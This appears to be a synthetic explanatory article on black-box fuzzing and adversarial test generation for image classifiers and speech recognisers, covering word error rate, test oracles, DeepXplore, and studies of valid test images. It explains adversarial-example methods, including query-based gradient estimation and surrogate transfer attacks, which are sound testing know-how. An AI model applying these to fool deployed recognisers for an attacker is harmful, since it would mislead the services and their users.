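# Black-box fuzzing and adversarial test generation for speech recognisers and image classifiers

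## Speech recognisers, image classifiers and testing from outside the model

Speech recognisers turn recorded speech into text, and image classifiers assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which perform long chains of arithmetic using numerical weights learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Developers usually measure such a system on a test set, a collection of recordings or pictures that people have labelled with the right answers. This can only reveal errors on inputs that somebody thought to collect. Black-box testing with generated inputs tries to find further errors from outside the model, using software that produces new recordings or pictures, feeds them to the system under test and checks its output. The methods come from fuzzing, which software engineers developed for ordinary programs, and from research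 on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network fail.

### What goes in and what comes out

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers as input. A common format is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The network computes a score for each category, and a last step usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The category with the highest score is the label. Some services return all the scores, while others return only the label.

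A speech recogniser takes in a waveform, a series of measurements taken thousands of times per second. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) describes the usual design. Software first converts the waveform into a log-mel spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound carries at each pitch and moment. The network then converts the spectrogram into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which make up the transcript. The transcript can be any length, and there is no fixed list of possible transcripts.

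Judging a label takes a single comparison. A transcript can be partly right, so testers count its errors against a reference, a transcript that a person has written or checked. The standard measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose the seven-word reference is "turn on the light in the kitchen" and the recogniser returns "turn on the night in kitchen". The recogniser has substituted "night" for "light" and deleted the second "the", so the rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 7, or about 28.6%. The formula counts both errors equally, although only the substitution would spoil the command. Because a recogniser can insert any number of words, the rate can exceed 100%.

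Two careful people can write different correct transcripts of the same recording, so a recogniser's score can depend on which one is used as the reference. A verbatim transcript keeps every "uh", repetition and false start, while an intended transcript keeps only what the speaker meant to say. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, scored one kind against the other. Although the two versions contained the same content words, they differed by a word error rate of 3.7% on TED-LIUM, a collection of recorded talks, and 12.1% on AMI, a collection of meetings. Changing only the reference moved the error rate of Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, from 5.7% to 7.3% on the talks. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) compared 11 recognisers on speech with labelled stuttering and found that their ranking depended heavily on which kind of transcript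 served as the reference.

*The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) points out that even the spelling of numbers affects the error rate, because it changes N. "It opened in nineteen eighty four" has six words and "it opened in 1984" has four, so a single mistake elsewhere in the sentence gives an error rate of 16.7% with the first spelling and 25% with the second. Testers therefore normalise both texts before scoring by removing punctuation and capitals, writing numbers consistently and dropping filler words. Normalisation does not settle every case, so the scoring tool in *asr_eval* (2026) lets annotators list several equally acceptable wordings at one point in the reference, or mark a stretch of poorly audible speech as open. Because a mismatch between transcript and reference does not prove a failure, automatic test generation for speech needs a carefully chosen oracle, the rule that decides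 whether an output is wrong.

### Fuzzing on ordinary programs

The word "fuzz" dates from 1990. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) recounts that Barton Miller and colleagues noticed that line noise on remote logins crashed programs, then deliberately fed random characters to 88 UNIX utilities. About a third of the programs they tested crashed or hung, according to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026). *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing broadly as running a program on inputs from a range that extends beyond what the program expects.

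Miller's first tool generated its inputs from scratch. Most later fuzzers start from seeds, which are existing and usually well-formed inputs, and work in a loop. The fuzzer picks a seed, applies a mutation (a small random change), runs the program on the result and checks for a failure. If feedback from the run shows something new, such as code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps the mutated input and mutates it again later. In work on neural networks, "fuzzing" nearly always means this loop of mutation and feedback.

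A recent experiment shows how well fuzzing suits ordinary software. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) fuzzed the standard versions of ten Linux utilities and new versions written by AI agents. They used the original random tools and AFL++, a fuzzer that mutates seeds and tracks which blocks of code each input reaches. They found 17 distinct crashes and 7 distinct hangs. One crash was in dash, a command shell that treats input bytes as signed numbers, so some become negative. One path through the code used a negative byte directly as a position in a table, so dash read memory outside the table and crashed. The testers did not need to know what dash should have printed, because a crash is wrong whatever the specification says.

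Hangs are a little less clear-cut. The calculator dc appeared to hang when a short random input made it compute an enormous power. The calculation should finish given enough time and memory, but Shafique and colleagues still counted it as a hang. They also examined reported hangs by hand, because some programs were only waiting for more input.

### Where the analogy with programs breaks

A neural network rarely crashes. An image classifier labels any grid of numbers of the right size, and a speech recogniser returns a transcript, perhaps an empty one, for almost any sound file. Testers therefore look for inference errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) defines an inference error as an output that deviates from the expected result for that input. The tester therefore needs an expected result, but a newly generated input doesn't come with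 one.

The one crash-like exception occurs when arithmetic inside a network produces "not a number", the computer's marker for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a deliberately badly written loss function (the formula for the error that training reduces). The classifier reached 98% accuracy on validation images, and no image in the dataset triggered a numerical error, but their fuzzer quickly found inputs that did. This is traditional fuzzing, with an oracle that needs no labels, but it catches only a small class of faults, and the fault in this experiment was planted.

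Code coverage also fails as feedback for neural networks. A fuzzer for ordinary programs checks whether an input reached new code. A network's code is mostly matrix multiplication, and its branches depend much more on the size of the matrices than on the picture, so different inputs tend to run the same lines. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that, for most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, a network's small computing units. Researchers have therefore proposed coverage measures based on values inside the network instead of lines of code. They disagree about whether higher coverage of this kind goes with finding more failures.

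Random input is also much less useful for testing an image classifier than for testing a command shell, which should survive any input. A picture of pure static has no correct label, so users don't care if a classifier labels it a parrot. Odena and Goodfellow therefore kept their mutated images to the right size and the normal range of pixel values, and in one variant limited how far a mutated image could differ from its seed.

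### Adversarial examples

The same limit on drift is central to the definition of an adversarial example. Let x be a seed that the system under test handles correctly, with correct label y, and let f(x) be the system's output. The tester looks for a perturbation d such that

x' = x + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ y

Here ‖d‖ is a norm, which measures the size of the change as a single number, and ε is the largest size that the tester allows. *Back in Black* (2021) names the two usual choices. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 8/255, all the values may change at once, but none by more than 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12.2, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives only 1. An L2 limit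 of 1 would therefore allow a conspicuous speck but not faint noise over the whole picture, and the L∞ limit of 8/255 does the reverse.

A small ε helps with the missing oracle. If the change is too slight to alter what the picture shows, the seed's correct label still applies to x', so no one needs to label the new picture. This assumes that the norm reflects how people perceive the change, which it does only approximately.

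The definition above covers untargeted adversarial examples, for which any wrong output will do. A targeted one must produce a particular wrong output t, so the condition becomes f(x') = t. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues give the example of "Turn on the light", which a recogniser might return as "Turn on the night". That counts as a success for an untargeted test. A targeted attack might require "unlock the front door", which is much harder to produce and closer to what a burglar would want. The researchers test without targets because they consider naming one impractical when transcripts can have any length and use any words. This seems the right choice for most testing, since the tester wants to know whether the system fails and cares little which wrong sentence it produces.

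### Levels of access

How a tester finds d depends on what the tester can observe. Studies of attacks on classifiers, including *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), sort methods by the information they need. Fuzzing research adds an intermediate level, where the tester gets some internal information but not the whole model. Combining these gives five levels of access, ordered from most to least.

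| Access | What the tester obtains | A realistic tester |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients (white-box) | The architecture, the weights and every intermediate value | A developer, or anyone who has downloaded an open recogniser |
| Internal representations (grey-box) | The outputs of some layers inside the network, without gradients | A carmaker's engineer whose supplier exposes a few layers of a camera classifier for diagnosis |
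| Output scores (black-box) | A score or probability for each class | A picture archive that pays for a labelling service with confidence values |
| Final label or transcript only (black-box) | One label or one text per input | A customer of a commercial transcription service |
| No queries (black-box) | Nothing until the finished tests are run | A public agency that prepares a sealed set of recordings for companies bidding on a captioning contract |

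A gradient shows, for each input value, how much the network's error would change if that value rose slightly. A tester can use it to change all 150,528 values of a picture in one step, each in the direction that increases the error. Internal representations alone don't give these directions, but they do show whether a mutated input has put the network into an unfamiliar state, and a fuzzer can use that as feedback.

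With output scores, the tester can estimate the gradient from outside the model by raising one pixel value slightly, then lowering it slightly, and dividing the difference in score by the difference in pixel value. Repeating this for every value takes about 301,000 queries for one estimate on one picture, so practical methods use sampling to reduce the number. If only the label comes back, small changes usually have no visible effect, because the label stays the same until the input crosses the boundary between two classes. Methods for this setting probe along that boundary, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that they take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. This many queries would be expensive on a paid service, and the provider might well notice them.

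A transcript can be slightly wrong, which makes it harder to judge than a label but more useful for guiding a search. The tester can count the words that have changed to see whether the last mutation helped. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues guide their search partly in this way, without access to the recogniser's internals.

A tester who cannot query the system at all needs a surrogate, a stand-in model that the tester fully controls. The tester uses the surrogate's gradients to compute perturbations and relies on some of them also fooling the real system, an effect called transfer. The approach goes back to Papernot and colleagues (2017), who, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), trained a substitute on a small amount of data and found that adversarial examples made on it could also fool the target. Their version needed the target's labels,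 so surrogates are also useful to testers who can send a limited number of queries.

### Systems in use in 2026

Image classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, or vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and compute relations among them. Speech recognisers vary more, but most have an encoder, which turns sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) distinguishes three generations. The oldest, such as Wav2Vec2, maps short slices of sound to characters with no model of language. The second includes Whisper, whose decoder writes one token at a time and learned a model of language from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. The newest systems feed the encoded sound into a large language model that was first trained on text.

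All three are still in use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking, listed 86 recognisers as of 27 March 2026, 74 of them open. On short English recordings, an open system from Cohere Labs had the lowest average word error rate, 5.42%, just ahead of a closed one from Zoom at 5.47%. That gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because the choice of reference transcript alone can change a score considerably. The order was clearer on recordings longer than 30 seconds, where the four best systems were all closed commercial services. ElevenLabs led at 7.32%, and the best open system had a rate of 9.73%. Anyone testing the strongest recognisers for long recordings therefore has to work from outside the model, usually with only a transcript. Surrogates are plentiful, though. In its post *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), Hugging Face counted about 27,000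 speech recognition models on its public model-sharing site in November 2025.

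## When a wrong output counts as a failure

A test generator reports a failure whenever its oracle rejects an output. Some reports are false alarms, caused by the generated input or the oracle rather than the system under test. A report is a real failure only if it meets three conditions. The input must be valid, meaning it still belongs to the task. The tester must know the correct label or transcript. The output must differ from it in a way that matters to the system's users.

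### Validity, a known answer and a difference that matters

A square-root function can reject a negative number, but an image classifier accepts any pixel grid of the right size, so the tester has to decide which inputs are fair tests. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels.

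Each condition can fail while the other two hold. A classifier of animals that receives a picture of a car will still return an animal, perhaps "cat". The picture clearly shows a car and "cat" is plainly wrong, but the input is invalid because no label on the list fits it. In another case, a generator alters a picture of a house number 5 until it shows a clear 1, while the tester's records still say 5. The classifier returns 1. The picture is valid, and confusing a 5 with a 1 would matter, but the recorded label is wrong, so the test wrongly reports a failure. Finally, a recogniser may return "10" where the reference has "ten". The recording is valid and the reference is correct, but most users would not care about the difference.

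Validity is different from realism. Riccio and Tonella point out that a digitally altered dog may look very strange and still be recognisable as an animal. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, are stricter and say that a cartoon-like image is arguably not a valid test even if people can identify the object. The choice should depend on where the system will be used, since software that sorts family photographs will receive cartoons and a camera on a bottling line will not.

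Whether a difference matters also depends on what the system is used for. Guo and colleagues define the expected result relative to a task specification and operating conditions, so the tester has to write both down. Labelling a tiger shark as a great white is a serious error in a survey of shark species but a minor one in a holiday album.

### Hard cases

An oracle that relies on the seed's label can give the wrong verdict when a mutation changes what people see in the image. For example, if a generator gradually adds ink to close the open top of a handwritten 4, people will at some point read it as a 9. The oracle then raises a false alarm if the classifier returns 9 and misses the error if it still returns 4. At intermediate stages, people disagree or hesitate, so the image has no agreed label and neither 4 nor 9 can count as a failure.

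Normalisation usually removes the difference between "ten" and "10". But the difference can matter if other software reads the transcript and accepts only digits. The tester should then make the digit format part of the reference.

Whether a wrong homophone counts as a failure depends on context. In "let's meet at noon", the sentence determines the spelling, so "meat" is a failure. If the recording contains only the word "meet", a fair oracle accepts both spellings. Names are harder still, because the audio is the same whether Catherine spells her name with a C or a K.

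In a long transcript, no threshold on word error rate can separate a dangerous one-word error from a harmless one. Suppose a doctor dictates a 300-word note that includes "the patient does not have chest pain", and the recogniser returns "the patient does now have chest pain". That single substitution gives a word error rate of 0.33%, but so would writing "a" for "the" elsewhere. The tester can count every mismatch that survives normalisation, which produces many trivial reports, or have people compare the meanings, which is slow. For automatic testing, the most practical rule seems to be to list critical words in advance, such as negations, numbers and drug names, and count errors in them as failures, although this will miss reversals of meaning that nobody foresaw.

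### Judging an output without a label

All these cases assume that somebody knows the correct answer. What software engineers call the oracle problem arises when the expected output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*). Test generators have three common ways around this problem, and each relies on an assumption that can fail.

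The simplest way to judge an output is to assume that the changed input keeps the seed's label, as with adversarial examples. The tester then needs only one query per test, but the assumption becomes weaker as changes accumulate, because enough of them can turn a 4 into a 9.

Another way is to check a metamorphic relation, a rule that links the correct outputs for two or more related inputs. Let f be the function that the system computes, X the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation over n inputs as

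R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2

R contains the combinations of n inputs and n outputs that are consistent with a correct system. The tester chooses one or more source inputs, builds follow-up inputs from them, runs the system on all of them and checks whether the combination of inputs and outputs is in R. For example, a program that judges the mood of a sentence should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label, whatever that label is.

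A relation can also hold between outputs that differ. For example, if a tester joins two recordings with a pause between them, the transcript of the joined recording should be the two separate transcripts in order. This relation involves three recordings (n = 3), and the tester can check it without knowing what either speaker said. A violation shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. A pass is weaker evidence, because a recogniser that returned an empty transcript for every recording would also pass. The method also assumes that the relation holds for the chosen inputs. An image classifier should give a starfish the same label when the picture is turned upside down, but not a 6, which becomes a 9.

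Differential testing runs the same input through several systems built for the same task and reports any disagreement. If the input is valid and has only one correct answer, a disagreement means that at least one system is wrong. The tester does not need a label or a rule about how outputs should relate. However, the method misses errors that all the systems share, so it assumes that they rarely make the same mistake.

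### DeepXplore and the errors that systems share

Pei and colleagues applied differential testing to neural networks in 2017 with their tool DeepXplore. They wanted to test networks on visible changes, such as darker pictures or dirt on a lens. Comparing the outputs of different networks lets a tester do this, at least in principle, without having people check every picture.

DeepXplore starts from an unlabelled seed x that all the networks assign to the same class c. It picks one network, j, at random and changes the picture so as to increase

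Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ · Fⱼ(x)[c]

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. The sum runs over all networks except j, and λ sets how strongly the search lowers network j's probability for c. A further term rewards activating neurons that earlier tests did not activate. The tool follows the gradient of the whole expression in small steps, applying only permitted changes such as uniform brightening, until network j and the others return different labels. The search is white-box because it needs gradients, but the oracle only compares labels, so a black-box tester can combine it with another kind of search.

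Pei and colleagues ran the tool with 2,000 seeds for each network and found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each of three photograph classifiers, and between 827 and 1,968 for each of three handwritten-digit classifiers. In their best-known example, a steering network correctly turned left for one picture of a road but turned right, towards the guardrail, for a slightly darker version.

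A disagreement does not identify which network is wrong. Pei and colleagues labelled the new pictures for retraining by a majority vote of the networks. The vote gives the wrong label when most of the networks make the same error. Suppose three networks all classify a carelessly written 7 as a 1. Because they agree, the tool reports nothing and accepts the picture as a seed with 1 as its starting class. If a change in brightness then leads one network to return 7, the tool reports a disagreement, and the vote labels the picture 1, so the only correct network is counted as wrong.

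Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find a mistake that all the networks make. They consider this a minor problem in practice because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. If the errors were also independent, three networks that each fail on 5% of inputs would all fail on the same input only 0.0125% of the time, or once in 8,000 inputs, which would support their view. If the same confusing features cause errors in all three, the figure could be as high as 5%, or one in 20.

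The networks in their own experiments were unlikely to be independent. The three digit classifiers were versions of one design, LeNet, trained on the same collection of digits, and two of the three photograph classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19, were closely related. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) used several networks as an oracle and found that some wrong outputs passed because all the networks gave similar labels, while the comparison flagged several inputs that had been handled correctly. They do not say how often either happened. They add that the same experts may build several of the systems and repeat their errors.

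A small experiment by Pei and colleagues supports this. They trained pairs of digit networks on slightly different sets of images and counted the search steps needed to make each pair disagree. The average was 257 steps when the training sets differed by 10,000 images and 616 when they differed by 100. When they differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. Differential testing therefore finds almost no disagreements between two nearly identical networks, even though the pair is no more likely to be right than either network alone.

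For speech, a tool called CrossASR compares recognisers on synthetic recordings and counts an error only if at least one recogniser returned the original text. This filters out some unintelligible recordings, along with any error that all the recognisers share.

### What people see in generated test images

To measure how often a generator's reports are false alarms, Riccio and Tonella compared five generators on three collections of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). They changed DeepXplore to test one classifier instead of comparing several. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images from the class "5" for each digit collection and 20 from the class "pizza" for ImageNet.

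The generators work in different ways. DeepXplore visibly changes pixels, while DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative network trained to produce new images from a short list of numbers called a latent vector. Sinvad changes a number in that vector, and Feature Perturbations changes values in the network's first layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into an outline and moves the points that control its curves. Riccio and Tonella did not run it on ImageNet because they found no suitable outline model for complex photographs.

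The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two people judged each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten digits or said the image showed none. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of images that people judged valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that kept the seed's label.

| Generator | House of change | MNIST digits | House numbers | ImageNet photographs |
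|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Visible pixel changes | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Faint pixel noise | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Latent vector | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative network | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than invalid images. On average, people judged 96% of the digits and 81% of the house numbers valid. But only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed a 5. Sinvad was the extreme case, as nearly all its house numbers looked real but few still showed a 5. A search that tries to lower a classifier's score for "5" can succeed by producing a different digit.

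The reported shares of valid images are probably too high. Riccio and Tonella discarded every image on which the two judges disagreed about validity, although their definition requires that people can label a valid image confidently. The judges agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 photographs and accepted 6 of those. Counting the disputed images as invalid would lower Sinvad's score from 60% to 30% and DeepJanus's score on house numbers from 61% to 46%.

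The low figure for DLFuzz on house numbers is odd, because faint noise should not change a digit. The seed images may be part of the reason, since they measure only 32 by 32 pixels and sometimes include neighbouring digits. Apart from one obvious picture per survey, included as an attention check, the judges saw only generated images, so the study cannot separate the effect of the noise from the difficulty of the originals. It also used only one starting class for each collection, and the results for "pizza" may not hold for the other 999 classes.

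Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a network trained on the classifier's own training images to compress an image and then reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unlike the training images. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images on average and agreed with the human judges in 78% of cases.

That agreement overstates how well the validators work. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including the four Sinvad images that both judges rejected, so their agreement with the judges equals the share of valid images. On MNIST, DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people had accepted, because the black background contained faint noise. Both validators rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, many of which people could read. Resemblance to the training data is therefore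 an unreliable guide to whether people can recognise an image. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed, which was the more common fault.

### Newer generators and the false alarms among their reports

Most newer image generators use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared them with two older kinds of generative network on five tasks, with 364 human assessors. The older kinds did well on simple digits, but on complex pictures, including ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more images that were valid, kept their label and fooled the classifier.

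Some newer methods rely on the system under test for part of the oracle. Weissl and colleagues prompt a diffusion model for a picture of, say, a hen, and accept it as a starting image if the classifier labels it a hen. They then adjust the generation until the classifier's label changes. The starting label comes from the prompt and the classifier itself, so their later check by people is essential. They ask people whether the original label still fits, how realistic the image looks and whether they are unsure. They report that people rated their images up to 90% more realistic than those of competing tools.

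Restricting the generator also helps keep test images valid. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) describes an experiment that kept latent vectors closer to the average of what the network had learned. People accepted 11 of 25 failure-inducing MNIST images (44%) as valid without the restriction, and 80% with a moderate restriction. The numbers are small, and there were only two assessors. They answered yes or no to whether an image was a valid example of a named class, which invites more agreement than a free choice among ten digits. Images closer to the average are also less likely to include the unusual inputs that a tester hopes to find.

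The highest rate of label preservation comes from *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses a language model and a diffusion model to alter existing pictures. Human assessors found that the original label still applied to 299 of 300 altered ImageNet pictures. In driving scenes, assessors agreed on only 13 cases, and pedestrians were still present in 11 of them (84.6%). If the generator removes a pedestrian, a detector that reports an empty road is correct and should not be counted as failing.

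The 299 of 300 cannot be set directly beside Riccio and Tonella's figures. The 300 pictures were a random sample of everything the method had generated, while Riccio and Tonella's judges saw only images that the classifier had got "wrong". Bad test images collect among the reported failures, because a good classifier changes its answer when the picture's true label changes. Let q be the share of generated images whose label has changed, and e the classifier's error rate on the rest. If the classifier reads all the changed images correctly, then

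share of false alarms among reports = q / (q + (1 − q) · e)

With q = 1/300 and a classifier that fails on 10% of the sound images, about 3% of the reports are false alarms. If the classifier fails on only 1%, the share rises to 25%. The same generator's reports therefore become less trustworthy as the system under test improves. Riccio and Tonella mention an earlier study of theirs in which failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid when the generator was testing a good classifier than a poor one. Testers should have people check a sample of the reported failures, even if an earlier check of all the generated images found few invalid ones.

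### Small changes and broad ones

If the seed was clear, a tight limit on the norm of a change protects the label well, but only when the limit applies to the total distance from the seed. Riccio and Tonella found that the pixel-based tools they tested either had no limit or limited only the size of each step, so small changes could add up to a large one.

Even a limit on the total distance can allow the wrong changes. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning six black pixels white may be enough to close the top of a 4 and make a 9, and has an L2 norm of about 2.4. Adding 0.15 to every pixel lays a thin grey haze over the picture and has a norm of about 4, yet nobody would read a different digit. An L2 limit of 3 would allow the new digit and forbid the haze. An L∞ limit of 8/255 would forbid both, which would keep the label correct but prevent the tester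 from learning how the classifier handles the haze.

The main drawback of small limits on changes to an image is that the tests stay close to pictures already collected. Riccio and Tonella argue that the noise such tests add seldom occurs in use unless a camera is faulty. They consider it more relevant to security, where an attacker can choose every pixel.

Fog, blur and lighting changes are closer to real camera conditions, but they are not guaranteed to preserve the label. Fog that leaves a lorry easy to recognise may hide a cyclist farther away. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some seeds almost completely white or black, and no one could recognise them. Even so, DeepXplore's visible changes kept the label in 79% of valid house numbers, against 50% for DLFuzz's faint noise, so broad changes are not always more likely to alter the label. Broad changes also test only the effects that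 somebody programmed, usually at a few strengths, whereas an adversarial search can combine thousands of tiny changes that no one would think of.

A tester who uses fog or blur can set the limit on distortion by human judgement instead of a norm. Before running the system under test, the tester shows people pictures with increasing distortion and notes the highest level at which they still agree on the label. The tester can reuse that limit for every classifier with the same task, although individual pictures may still need checking.

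## How fuzzing searches for failures with and without model internals

A limit on distortion, whether a norm or a density of fog that people have checked, takes effect at one step of the fuzzing loop. For an image classifier, the whole loop looks like this:

```
queue = images that the system under test labels correctly
failures = empty list

repeat until time or queries run out:
    seed = choose an image from queue
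    new = mutate(seed)
    if new breaks the validity limit: discard it and start the next round
    output = run the system under test on new
    if the oracle rejects output: add new to failures
    else if the feedback marks new as promising: add new to queue
```

A fuzzer can run the system and compare labels without access to the model's internals. Fuzzers differ mainly in how they choose and mutate seeds and what they use as feedback.

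### The steps that use internals

TensorFuzz, which Odena and Goodfellow used to find numerical errors in 2018, adds random noise to images and records the activation values, the numbers that neurons compute, for each input. If a mutated image's values are far enough from the closest earlier set, TensorFuzz adds the image to the queue. DeepHunter, a later tool, shifts, rotates and stretches images or changes their pixel values. It keeps an image if neurons produce values in ranges that earlier tests did not reach. Both tools need model internals to decide which images to keep, but can mutate images and judge labels without them.

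DLFuzz needs internals for mutation as well, because it follows gradients to find noise that activates more neurons. CAGFuzz (2019) separates mutation from the system under test. Its generator is a neural network trained on general image collections, so it can alter seeds for many classifiers. CAGFuzz still uses neuron coverage to guide the search, which requires reading activations inside the system under test. A tester who sees only labels could therefore use the generator but would need another rule for managing the queue.

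Some fuzzers repair a mutated image that breaks the validity limit instead of discarding it. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) pulls each pixel back into the permitted range around the original seed. If a pixel starts at 100, the limit is 8 steps, and three successive mutations each add 4, the pixel stops at 108 instead of reaching 112. Measuring from the original seed stops small changes from building up in the way Riccio and Tonella found in earlier pixel-based tools.

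Fuzzers also differ in what they do with a failure. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) removes a misclassified image from the queue, as in the pseudocode. Zhang and Sui put it back and give it a high "energy", a weight that sets how often the fuzzer chooses it. An image gets 10 points for new coverage and 100 for a failure, so one that only fails is ten times as likely to be chosen as one that only adds coverage. This helps collect many failures quickly, but a large share may be small variations on failures already found.

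### Choosing the next seed

If a few seeds keep producing promising mutations, a fuzzer can spend most of its time on them and neglect the rest of the test set. TensorFuzz's selection rule makes this likely. According to Vekariya and colleagues, it picks from a pool that by default holds six images, the five newest in the queue and one drawn at random from the whole queue. When the newest images all descend from the same seed, TensorFuzz usually picks another descendant of that seed.

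DeepHunter lowers an image's chance of selection each time the fuzzer mutates it:

P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ while g(s) < (1 − p_min) · γ, and P(s) = p_min afterwards

Here g(s) is the number of times the fuzzer has mutated image s, γ controls how quickly the chance falls, and p_min is the lowest value it can reach. With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.2, a new image starts at 1, falls to 0.5 after 10 mutations and stays at 0.2 from the 16th. A seed with many descendants can still take up most of the effort, because DeepHunter counts mutations separately for each image in the queue and a mutated image enters with a count of zero.

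Vekariya and colleagues propose equalised sampling, which counts mutations for each original seed and skips a seed once its count passes 100. They tested this rule and the other two with seven coverage criteria on four image collections, giving 84 set-ups. The collections were MNIST, SVHN, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories). Each run lasted 15,000 rounds and started from all the test images that the network labelled correctly, which numbered between 7,400 and 24,166. The mutations imitated conditions such as fog, rain, motion blur and changes in brightness, with no limit on the norm.

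With equalised sampling, 77.58% of seeds on average led to at least one failure, compared with 64.61% under DeepHunter's rule and 6.99% under TensorFuzz's. The advantage over DeepHunter was large on traffic signs (83.10% against 65.00%) but almost absent on SVHN (48.82% against 48.10%). Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many SVHN seeds fail to trigger new coverage under any selection rule. The number of rounds probably matters too, because if each round picks one seed, 15,000 rounds can reach at most 62% of SVHN's 24,166 seeds.

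The improvement seems to come mainly from the way the algorithm works through the queue. The cap of 100 can't explain most of the gain by itself, since a fuzzer could stay within the cap and still use all 15,000 rounds on about 150 seeds. Changing the cap to anything between 50 and 250 also moved the share of productive seeds by only about one percentage point.

### The cost of coverage feedback

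The seven coverage criteria differed far more in running time than in results. The fastest measures how far an image's internal representation lies from the average for its class, and its runs averaged about 128 minutes. It needs the output of only one layer, so a grey-box tester can use it. The slowest divides each neuron's normal range into 1,500 sections and checks which ones the tests have reached. Its runs averaged 2 days, 4 hours and 29 minutes overall, and about six and a half days on CIFAR-100.

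Runs guided by different coverage criteria ended with broadly similar coverage, even on measures that had not guided them. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that testers should choose a criterion that takes little compute, which is sensible advice for those who have already decided to use coverage. But all 84 set-ups used coverage guidance, so the experiment cannot show whether such guidance finds more failures than the same mutations without it.

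### Retraining on the failures

Vekariya and colleagues also retrained the networks on failures found with one coverage criterion and tested them on failures found with other criteria. Mean accuracy on the held-out failures rose from 2.82% to 80.36%. The gains ranged from 61.51 percentage points on SVHN to 86.78 on MNIST, and the choice of criterion made little difference.

These gains are weak evidence that retraining reduces natural failures, such as errors on photographs taken in real fog. The starting accuracy was close to zero because the fuzzer had selected images that the network got wrong. The held-out images came from the same kinds of mutation as the training images, and many probably came from the same seeds, so the network had been retrained on very similar images. A stronger test would use new photographs of different scenes taken in bad weather.

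To check for side effects, Vekariya and colleagues measured accuracy on the original test set and report that it fell by 0.37 points on average. The fuzzed training images were altered copies of test images and carried their labels, but they treat the test set as independent because they did not retrain on the original images. The overlap could hide some of the damage from retraining, and it may help explain why accuracy on the original CIFAR-100 test set rose by more than three points.

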